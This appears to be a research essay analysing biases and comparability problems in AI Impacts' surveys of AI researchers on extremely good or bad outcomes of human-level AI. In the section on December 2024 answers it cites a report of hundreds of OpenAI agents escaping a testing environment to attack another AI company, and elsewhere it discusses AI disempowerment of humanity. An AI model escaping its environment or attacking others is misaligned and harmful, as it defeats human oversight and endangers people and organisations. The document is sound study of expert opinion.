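The researcher's opinion is the same in every cell, but with a weight of one sixth, the reported risk doubles from 5% to 10% when the list shrinks from five categories to two. The bias is also much larger for unlikely outcomes than for likely ones. Someone who believes a category has a 20% chance would report 20% on a five-category list whatever the weight, because the belief already matches the equal share.

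Dividing a category has a similar effect to shortening the list. Suppose AI Impacts replaced "extremely bad" with "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", making six options in all. With a weight of one sixth on an even split across the options, the researcher who believes the risk is 2% would put 7.2% on the two combined, up from 5.0% on the single category.

The balance of good and bad options also affects the answers. AI Impacts' five options include two good and two bad, so splitting probability equally among the five would put 40% on good outcomes and 40% on bad ones. A list with three bad options and one good one would make the same respondents' answers more pessimistic.

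### Testing the model on researchers' answers

If AI researchers had spread their probability evenly, the median for "extremely bad" would be 20%. It is 5% in every AI Impacts wave with a published figure, so most respondents have moved a long way from an equal share. The weighted average also limits how strongly the equal share can pull on them. Someone who believes the risk is zero would report λ × 20%, so a report of 5% implies a λ of 25%. For the same report, a higher belief implies a lower λ, so the median respondent's λ is at most 25%.

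For many others the pull must be smaller still. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put 0% on "extremely bad", which under this formula is possible only if they felt no pull. The form may help to explain this, because its boxes start at 0% and respondents may work upwards from zero instead of downwards from 20%. Someone who thinks extinction absurd can leave that box at 0% and fill in the others.

A 5% median rules out a strong pull towards equal shares, but a weak one could still account for much of the number. If equal shares have a weight of one sixth in the answer, a person who believes the risk is 2% would report 5%. If the weight is 10%, a person who believes the risk is about 3.3% would report the same. A reported 5% matches the person's belief only if there is no pull at all. The 2016 median for "more or less neutral" doesn't help to measure the pull, because it was exactly 20%, as was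 the median for "extremely good". A respondent could give that answer after thinking hard about neutral futures, or by following the list without any idea of the probability.

The direct question offers another test, since it has no list of categories. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) argued that a question about a single event encourages people to think of two possibilities, that it happens or that it doesn't, and to start by giving each a probability of one half. The paper compared two questions about the hottest day of the coming week. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest, and whether it will be Sunday, suggests seven.

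If partition dependence pulls answers toward an equal share for each category, that share is 50% for the extinction-or-disempowerment question and 20% for "extremely bad". If respondents had the same beliefs in both questions and gave the equal share the same weight λ, the two means would differ by λ × 30 points. In 2023 the mean for the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 7.2 points above the mean for "extremely bad", which implies an average weight of 24% and an average belief of about 5.5%. Partition dependence alone could therefore produce the whole gap.

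The 24% estimate is somewhat doubtful. In 2022 the gap between the means was only 1.7 points, which implies a weight of about 6%. That figure is rough because only 149 people answered the general version, but a basic habit of mind should not become four times as strong in fourteen months. The 24% is also hard to reconcile with the individual answers. If everybody gave that much weight to an even split, nobody could report less than 4.8% on the five-option question, yet about 42% of the 2023 respondents reported less than 5%. The 24% would have to be an average across some people who were strongly affected and others who were not affected at all.

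Fox and Clemen found less bias among people with more knowledge, so researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social impacts should be pulled less towards 50%. If researchers really believe the risks are low, those who have thought more about them should then report lower risks than their colleagues. AI Impacts found that they report similar or somewhat higher risks. This is only weak evidence against a large pull, because people who worry about AI are also more likely to have spent time thinking about it.

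### Ranges in place of numbers

The ranges offered in a survey question can also influence answers. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the low scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the high scale.

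People seem to assume that the researchers know what is normal and have put typical viewers near the middle of the scale, so they place themselves relative to that middle. This changed the answers a great deal, even for something people do every day. The effect would probably be larger for estimates of the chance of human extinction, which nobody can look up or remember.

Suppose a survey asked about the risk of extinction and offered five equal bands, from 0–20% up to 81–100%, as AI Impacts does for its question about an intelligence explosion. A researcher who puts the risk at one in a million and one who puts it at 15% would have to tick the same box. Both might also choose a higher box to avoid looking complacent. A scale running from "less than 0.01%" to "more than 10%" might instead push answers down, since 10% would look extreme.

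In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience chose from ranges instead of typing numbers. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Researchers who typed their own numbers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The study lists several possible reasons for the difference, including the ranges, the self-selected audience, the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

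Nobody assigned the ranges at random, so their effect is unknown. In the television experiment the share of heavy viewers a little more than doubled, whereas the Harvard median was about ten times the researchers' median. The ranges could have contributed to this gap, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk from AI are likely to be more worried than most, which probably explains more of it.

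### Percentages and odds

Letting people type a number avoids suggesting a range, but survey designers must still choose a unit. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Some first saw the odds of a few unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, this group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered without this help. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

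If AI researchers behaved the same way, the 5% median would mean very little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. Grace doubts that the effect is large. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she points out that many researchers gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to interpret as tiny fractions of a percent, and that she had seen the effect reported only once.

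She adds that if the effect were general, people would often lower their estimates after thinking about the subject for longer, since they would come across other unlikely events along the way. The survey shows no sign of this among researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social impacts. This argument has the weakness already mentioned, because worry may have led those researchers to think about the subject in the first place.

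The experiment also changed two things at once, by showing participants examples of rare events and giving them a different answer format. The format makes very small numbers easy to write. The examples may work more like Schwarz's television scale, by leading participants to place the risk from AI among events like lightning strikes. A list of more likely disasters could have raised the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of examples or no examples and percentages or odds, and they would need to vary the examples.

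Even then, a lower number would not necessarily be more accurate. People may type 5% because it is the smallest number that feels like a proper answer, or write "1 in 10 million" because the form prompts them to use large denominators. The experiment shows that at least some educated people don't have a stable probability in mind before they are asked, so the format helps determine their answer.

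### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published test that randomised the number or labels of outcome categories in an AI survey. AI Impacts varies the direct question, the forecasting formats and the definition of safety research, but not the five options. Müller and Bostrom labelled the worst category differently from AI Impacts, but they also surveyed different people in different years, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of the label.

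AI Impacts could easily test this by splitting its respondents into three equal groups. One group would get the usual five options, another would get "extremely good", "extremely bad" and everything in between, and the third would get only "extremely bad" and anything else. "Extremely bad" would have the same label and example in all three versions, and consistent respondents would give it the same probability in every version.

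A sample the size of the 2023 wave, in which 2,704 people answered the five-option question, would give about 900 people per group. If their answers varied about as much as those to the direct question, the means of two groups would typically differ by about one point by chance. With a weight of one sixth, Fox and Clemen's model predicts that the two-way group's mean would be five points higher than the five-way group's, and the three-way group's about two points higher than the five-way group's. The survey could easily detect the five-point difference, but would detect the two-point difference with less certainty.

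Researchers could separately vary the example, showing some respondents "e.g. human extinction", others "e.g. permanent global dictatorship" and the rest no example. AI Impacts could still compare results across years if it kept the original question for half of the sample.

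## Whether results from different years can be compared

AI Impacts has kept the wording of the five-option question since 2016, but a difference between two waves may not reflect a change of opinion, because other things that affect the answers have changed. The number of people invited grew about twelvefold between 2016 and 2024, a shrinking share of them replied, and the order of the questions changed in 2023.

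| Wave | Authors on the list | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | The same six venues, 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The number of invitations for 2022 was calculated from the response rate. The 2023 figure leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work, but the 2024 figure may include such addresses. With those addresses included, the 2023 response rate was 14%, so the drop to 10% may be a little smaller than it looks.

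### Labels and definitions

The surveys of 2012 and 2013 differ most from the rest. Müller and Bostrom labelled the worst category "existential catastrophe", a term that also covers futures in which people survive. Respondents who knew the term may have given the category a higher probability than they would have under the later label, "e.g. human extinction". Those who didn't may have taken it to mean extinction, in which case the new label made little difference.

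Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI probably had the opposite effect. Respondents who picture machines that match an ordinary worker have less reason to expect extinction than those who picture machines that beat people at everything. Nobody has measured either effect, so the net result is unknown.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues showed respondents the definition of HLMI, whereas respondents in 2016 had to recall it from earlier in the questionnaire. People who forget that HLMI covers every task may imagine something closer to present software and put less probability on both extremes, so showing the definition should raise the probabilities of both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Instead, the median for "extremely good" stayed at 20% and the median for "extremely bad" fell from 5% to 2%. But Zhang and colleagues also lowered the threshold for HLMI for most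 respondents, which could have cancelled the effect of the reminder.

### From two venues to six

AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022, but the conferences had grown. The 2022 response rate implies a list of more than 8,000 authors, so most of them can't have been on the 2016 list. Newer researchers seem slightly more worried. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. More newcomers would therefore raise the later figures a little.

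The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. Grace and colleagues infer that researchers became somewhat less optimistic, and answers to a question that didn't ask for percentages support this inference. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to safety research rose from 49% to 68% over the same years. With 167 and 263 answers, a rise that large would almost never occur by chance. But it could reflect the opinions of people who joined the field between the surveys as much as any change of mind among those already in it.

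In 2023 AI Impacts added ICLR, a machine-learning conference similar to NeurIPS and ICML, along with the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and two conferences that cover a wider range of AI, AAAI and IJCAI. To check whether the new venues had changed the results, Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with people who had not. The two groups' forecasts of when HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible differed by about three months. The difference was less than half a year for most individual tasks, but about six years for the full automation of labor.

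This compares like with like only for dates. The paper reports that the two groups had "very similar opinions", but the table supporting that statement contains no answers about good and bad outcomes. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers and, according to its blog, open-source code for reanalysing them. If the released data include each person's venues, anyone could calculate the 2023 results for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone and compare them with the 2022 results.

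### The fall from 14% to 9%

The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The five-point drop in the mean is too large to be due to chance. Even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread, it would be about three times the typical chance difference between samples this large.

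The new venues can't easily explain the drop from 14% to 9% either. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If their mean had stayed at 14%, the other 42% would have needed a mean of about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. The two groups' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive differ by three months, so the groups are unlikely to differ sevenfold about its dangers.

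Many people also left the 2022 survey early. Only 559 of its 738 respondents answered the five-option question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who left were the least worried, the 2022 mean was too high. But even if all 179 missing people had answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%, so early departures could explain at most about two thirds of the fall.

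The order of the questions also changed. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' FAQ, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality just before they saw the five options. These ratings were new that year. Someone who has just thought about deepfakes may be more inclined to put bad futures under "on balance bad" than under "extremely bad". In 2022, the five-option question probably came late in the survey, since the number of people who answered it was close to the 536 who finished. AI Impacts chose at random who would rate the risks, so comparing the two halves of the 2023 sample would show how much the ratings affected the answers.

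A real fall in worry is the least convincing explanation. If researchers had become a third less worried about extinction, the mean for the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question should have dropped from 15.7% to about 10%, but it rose slightly to 16.2%. ChatGPT was also launched in the fourteen months between the waves, and two open letters about AI risk were widely publicised, which would be more likely to raise concern. The mean probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell, which a change in the order of the questions might cause.

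### Why medians jump

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both years, although the share of people who gave at least 10% fell by ten points. Round-number answers may explain the low median in 2019, and they can also make a tiny change look large. The table shows two invented surveys of 1,001 people who choose among four answers.

| Answer | People in survey A | People in survey B |
|---|---|---|
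| 1% | 250 | 250 |
| 5% | 261 | 241 |
| 10% | 290 | 310 |
| 30% | 200 | 200 |
| Share at 10% or more | 49% | 51% |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 10.4% | 10.5% |

In survey B, twenty people have moved from 5% to 10%. The middle answer, the 501st from the bottom, is now 10%, so the median doubles while the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point. The median can also stay at 5% despite a large change in the answers, as long as more than half of them are at least 5% and fewer than half are at least 10%.

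The 2022 wave came close to such a jump. About 268 of the 559 respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, and the median would have been 10% if another dozen had. Journalists could then have reported that the risk doubled between 2016 and 2022 and halved by 2023.

In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 respondents to the general version of the direct question gave at least 10%. If about forty more of them had done so, the median would have been 10%, as it was in 2024.

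Pooling the three versions of the question gives a steadier comparison. In 2023, about 46.5% of all answers were at least 10%, and the mean was 16.6%. Portfolio.hu gives 51% and 18.2% for 2024. If the mix of versions was similar in both years, these increases are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so the answers probably did go up, though by roughly a tenth. Other measures of concern didn't rise. The share of respondents who saw misinformation as a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share for manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%.

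### Who replies

A change in who replied could explain a rise of a tenth. If people who would answer 10% or more became 1.2 times as likely to reply, relative to everyone else, as they were in 2023, the pooled share would rise from 46.5% to 51% without anybody changing their mind. With the response rate down by about a third, a shift of that size in who replied is quite possible, though there is no direct evidence that it happened.

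In 2023, the median probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was 5%, and 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%. The median among everyone on the list would be below 5% only if people who would give at least 5% were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as people with lower estimates.

Grace and her colleagues tried to keep any such bias small. They described the topic in the 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress", paid $50 for an answer and sent several reminders. They also looked up public details for 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and women 66% as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

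These differences show that some groups reply much less than others. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics were not significantly related to people's answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the sample. People who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% to the extinction-or-disempowerment question, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so the results would probably have shown more worry with a fuller sample from Asia.

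Demographic checks can't detect a bias that depends on people's opinions. Grace therefore uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median for the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

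The same check can't show how much campaigners raise the averages, because the paper's figures conflict. According to one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of more than 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%, since it would mean that almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount about the subject gave such a high answer. The 71% is probably a mistake.

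Grace defends the response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its work competently, but not that the people who replied resemble those who didn't, since a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

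She also tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, to see whether links to the AI safety community attracted particular people. Before reminders, the response rate was 8–9% with every logo. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

### Researchers who publish less

As the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less at the six venues, academics make up more of the sample. This could shift the answers over time even if nobody changed their mind. Company staff on the list may also be less likely to reply, if they behave like other industry researchers.

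Interviews suggest that a survey with too few company researchers would probably yield too high a probability for the middle outcome categories. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would lead to explosive growth. People who expect explosive growth have more reason to put probability on both extreme categories.

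The 2023 answers are only slight evidence that industry and academic respondents differ. The median probability given to "extremely good" was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both groups. But industry includes many companies that don't build advanced systems, so the comparison may understate the difference between academics and people at companies that do. Field and colleagues also didn't choose their 25 interviewees at random.

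### The record of expert polls

Some critics object to polling experts about AI's future at all. The philosopher Émile Torres told reporters that such polls "don't have a good track record", according to the news site BreezyScroll, and cited 2012 research in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than those of non-experts. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, that specialists often forecast badly, and that answers which vary so much from person to person can't all be close to the truth.

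Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 fourteen months later. The check on venues rules out the wider sample as the cause, so at least one of the two forecasts was a long way off. They reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging helps if the errors cancel out, but not when a question's wording pushes most people the same way.

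In her October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives two other reasons to ask researchers. First, people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproves this even if the estimates are poor. Second, governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She adds that the numbers are rough estimates and a reason for more careful study.

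Torres and Grace are mostly addressing different questions, since the survey can be a good record of what researchers think and a poor guide to what will happen. Comparing results from different years requires only a good record of opinion. Poor forecasting still matters indirectly, because people without a settled estimate are more easily swayed by question order or that month's news.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that surveys like this one may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That optimism can mean believing that HLMI will arrive soon, and people who believe this may still fear the result.

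AI Impacts showed the 100-year version of the extinction question to only about a quarter of respondents, and some readers mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to its subject. More could have done so in 2022, when only 73% finished.

### Answers from December 2024

The latest answers were about 21 months old by the publication date Portfolio.hu reports, so the respondents couldn't have known about the events that now dominate discussion of AI risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes several, including hundreds of OpenAI agents escaping a testing environment to attack another AI company, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone. AI systems have also become far more capable since the survey. These developments could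 easily have raised the estimates, but no wave of the survey has measured their effect.

Newer polls can't simply replace the missing wave. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 wave, only 34% chose a slower pace. But AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, with options from "much slower" to "much faster" and none for stopping. A researcher could prefer the current pace overall and still want to slow the few leading companies.

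### Which comparisons hold

| Comparison | Verdict | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 with any later survey | Fails | The people, the label, the definition of HLMI and the type of average all differ |
| "Extremely bad", 2016 to 2019: median from 5% to 2% | Fails as a sign of less worry | A few round-number answers can move the median this far, and the overall scores are similar |
| "Extremely good", 2016 to 2022: median from 20% to 10% | Probably holds | The wording and conferences are the same, and support for safety research rose too |
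| "Extremely bad", 2022 to 2023: mean from 14% to 9% | Doubtful as a change of opinion | The order of the questions changed and many people left the 2022 survey early |
| Date of HLMI, 2022 to 2023: 2060 to 2047 | Holds | Authors at the old and new venues gave nearly the same dates |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 2023 to 2024: median from 5% to 10% | Fails as a doubling, doubtful as a small rise | The mean rose by two points and fewer people replied |

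## Disagreement hidden inside the categories

The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although individual answers ranged from 0% to well above 50%. A median doesn't show how much researchers disagree, or whether they mean the same thing by a category. Two people who both give 5% to "extremely bad" may be thinking of quite different futures.

### What each respondent answered

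In the 2023 post warning readers about the 5% median, AI Impacts also charted every answer from 2016 and 2022. Grace drew each respondent as a vertical bar divided among the five categories and sorted the bars by the probability given to "extremely bad". At one end of the 2022 chart are people who gave it 0%, and at the other are those who gave it at least 50%. The latter group grew from 3% of respondents in 2016 to 9% in 2022, which Grace called the most notable change.

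The 2022 block contained about 50 of the 559 people who answered the question. A rise from 3% to 9% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. People who left the survey early can't explain it either, since the share would have been almost 7% even if all 179 of them had given less than 50%. But most of the people on the 2022 list were not on the 2016 one, so the rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

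These 50 people, 9% of respondents, each gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%, so they contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in its 2022 mean. Without them, the mean would have been about 10% at most. The other means that year were 24% for "extremely good", 26% for "on balance good", 18% for "more or less neutral" and 17% for "on balance bad".

The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least 50% almost certainly fell below 9% in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents gave it at least 25% that year and that the mean was 9%. If 9% of respondents had still given at least 50%, nearly everyone else would have had to give the lowest possible answer in their range to keep the mean that low. The fall in the mean may have come from the new question order, so the most worried respondents may be as sensitive to the questionnaire as everyone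 else.

### Worried optimists

For 2023, Grace and colleagues drew a similar chart of 800 randomly chosen answers, sorted from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. They found that 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". This is a loose test, because it counts someone who gives only 1% to each. Grace and colleagues use a threshold of 5% for their other figures.

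About 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they gave more total probability to the two good categories than to the two bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that people with high hopes usually have serious worries too.

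About 33% of all respondents were therefore optimists who gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Since 57.8% of all respondents gave it that much, more than half of the people who saw a substantial risk of disaster still thought good outcomes more likely than bad. A journalist could correctly report either that two thirds of AI researchers expect good outcomes to be more likely or that most of them see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. About a third of the researchers fit both descriptions.

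A net optimist can still be very worried. Someone who assigns probabilities of 15%, 25%, 25%, 5% and 30% to the five categories from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" gives 40% to good outcomes and 35% to bad ones. This person counts as a net optimist despite seeing a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Divided groups and doubtful individuals

A mean of 50% can come from people who are sure of opposite outcomes or from people who are all unsure. The table compares two invented groups of 100 researchers.

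| | Divided group | Doubtful group |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 researchers | 100% extremely good | 50% extremely good, 50% extremely bad |
| Other 50 researchers | 100% extremely bad | 50% extremely good, 50% extremely bad |
| Mean for "extremely good" | 50% | 50% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 50% | 50% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 50% | 50% |

The divided group's median is 50% only because the median of an even number of answers is, by convention, the midpoint of the middle two, which here are 0% and 100%. If one pessimist became an optimist, the median would drop to 0%.

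A government consulting these groups should treat them differently. Half of the researchers in the divided group will be completely wrong whatever happens, so it would be worth finding out what each side thinks the other has overlooked. New evidence may not help, because someone who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% cannot rationally revise it. Nobody in the doubtful group has an answer to give, but everyone is open to evidence, and they would probably all support research into the risk.

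For a question about a single event, there is a simple way to measure how much of a group's uncertainty comes from disagreement. If *m* is the mean probability, then

*m* × (1 − *m*) = *V* + *W*.

*V* is the variance of the individual probabilities and measures how much people differ from each other. *W* is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*) over all respondents, where *p* is one person's probability, and measures how unsure people are on average. For "extremely bad", *V* + *W* is 0.25 in both invented groups, but it is all *V* in the divided group and all *W* in the doubtful group.

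Grace and colleagues publish the standard deviation of answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question, and its square is *V*. In 2023, answers to the general version had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The total uncertainty is therefore 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136 and *V* is 0.23² = 0.053, so disagreement accounts for about 39% of the total. The share is between 37% and 43% for every version of the question in 2022 and 2023.

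By this measure, AI researchers are somewhat closer to the doubtful group than to the divided one, though they disagree a lot. The middle half of the answers to the general version spanned 19 points, almost four times the median. The measure is approximate. Typing mistakes and misread questions count as disagreement, which makes the share too high. If answers drift towards an even split, they differ less than people's beliefs do, which makes the share too low.

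Answers to other questions are consistent with many respondents sharing doubts about the outcome. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which would be surprising if half the field were certain that everything would go well. They were more divided about speed, with 35% saying that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic and 38% saying that faster progress would, but researchers who are equally unsure about the outcome can still disagree about what to do.

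### What a single score loses

The single score that Zhang and colleagues computed does not show how each person spread their probability across the outcomes. The table illustrates this with some possible answers, scored on an evenly spaced scale from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad".

| Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Score | Variance |
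|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The person in the first row, who expects either a wonderful future or something like extinction, gets the same score as the person in the fourth row, who expects HLMI to have little effect. In the last two rows, someone who sees a one in four chance of disaster gets the same score as someone who is sure that things will go fairly well. The variance, which measures how widely a person's probability is spread over the scale, differs between the answers in each pair. Researchers could publish it next to the score without asking respondents any more questions.

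The mean score in 2019 was 0.59. It would have been about 0.6 if everyone had given 65% to "extremely good" and 35% to "extremely bad". The medians that year, such as 2% for "extremely bad", rule that out, but nobody could tell from the score alone.

A score can reflect changes that a median doesn't. AI Impacts' means for 2022 give a score of about 0.29 on this scale, down from the 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for 2016. Researchers had become noticeably less positive on average, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. The score alone doesn't distinguish lower hopes from greater fears, but the individual answers suggest both.

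### Agreeing about the future and disagreeing about the category

The calculations so far assume that respondents put the same futures in the same categories. That is doubtful for futures in which humanity survives but loses something important.

One such future is permanent rule by AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems with a large enough advantage over humanity could keep humans alive with few resources, because the machinery needed to protect people would use only a small part of the resources set aside for them. People might even flourish within those limits. The argument depends on AI systems caring at least a little about humans, which might result from training on human writing.

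Suppose five researchers are all certain that this will happen, and that people will be safer, healthier and much richer than today.

- Ana compares it with the present and answers "extremely good", since human flourishing would grow rapidly.
- Ben agrees about the benefits but minds the loss of self-government, so he answers "on balance good".
- Chloe thinks the gains and the loss cancel out, and answers "more or less neutral".
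- David thinks that freedom matters more than wealth, and answers "on balance bad".
- Ewa compares it with everything that humanity could have achieved by itself, and answers "extremely bad".

If five respondents expect exactly the same future but disagree about its value, each could give 100% to a different one of five categories. The mean would then be 20% for every category, which could be mistaken for uncertainty about what will happen. Respondents can also give the same answer while expecting different futures. A researcher who expects extinction and one who expects a comfortable life under AI rule could both give 100% to "extremely bad".

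The extinction-or-disempowerment question avoids some of this confusion. All five would probably count permanent AI rule as disempowerment of the human species, although Ana might say it wasn't severe. But their answers can't show that they disagree about whether such a future would be bad.

Some people reject the idea that losing control to AI is bad by definition. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding argues that it isn't even roughly true that human control is good and loss of control is bad. He is concerned with s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale, and thinks it is unclear whether they would be greater under human control or under AI. A respondent who agrees might divide futures by how much suffering they contain, with little regard for who is in charge.

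A stable dictatorship raises a different difficulty, because humans would still be in control, but only a few of them. To prevent this, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests buying military AI from several providers and making AI systems refuse to help with coups. It also warns that ordinary people may lose much of their bargaining power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and AI systems could replace them, so a future dictatorship might last far longer than any in the past.

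How long a dictatorship lasts could decide which category it belongs in. Many people live under dictatorships now, and a respondent who pictures similar ones might answer "on balance bad", while someone who pictures a dictatorship that never ends might consider it as final as extinction. The question that asks directly about "disempowerment of the human species" leaves this unclear. A dictator is human, so respondents have to decide whether the phrase covers a world in which a few people hold all the power.

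The neutral category is just as open to interpretation. A respondent could use it for a world that HLMI hardly changes, or one where huge benefits and huge losses cancel out. Others may use it to mean "I don't know", because the middle of a scale is a natural place for probability they aren't sure where to put.

### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

Finer categories can show where these disagreements lie. In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how good the future would be in several scenarios. His colleague Rob Bensinger had asked him to sort the possibilities into seven categories. The category definitions refer to the "reachable universe", the part of space that humanity could get to before physics or other civilisations stopped it.

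| Category | Meaning | Soares's estimate if nobody ever builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
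| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | As above, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Almost 0% |

The percentages come from odds Soares gave for a world in which humanity also avoids being conquered by aliens. If humans instead build superintelligence and give it the aims they would ideally want, he considers strong utopia all but certain. If they build one with other aims, he expects it to destroy humanity and sees about a 90% chance of a universe that mostly lacks conscious experience.

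Soares therefore puts most futures in which AI kills everyone under "unconscious meh", which has two categories below it. AI Impacts uses the same event as its example of the worst category. Soares is one of the people most worried about extinction from AI, so his placement isn't a sign of indifference. The two lists use different baselines. On Bensinger's list, an empty universe is worth nothing, and a future has to be worse than nothing to count as a dystopia. On AI Impacts' five-option list, most respondents probably compare the future with the present, and by that standard an empty universe is a catastrophe.

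The lists also differ at the good end. Most people would probably call a reachable universe full of fairly happy people "extremely good", but it would rank only third on Bensinger's list. Soares gives humanity an 82% chance of some kind of utopia if it never builds superintelligence, but he still calls never building it a huge tragedy compared with how good the future could be. A survey with five options would record him as a strong optimist about that scenario.

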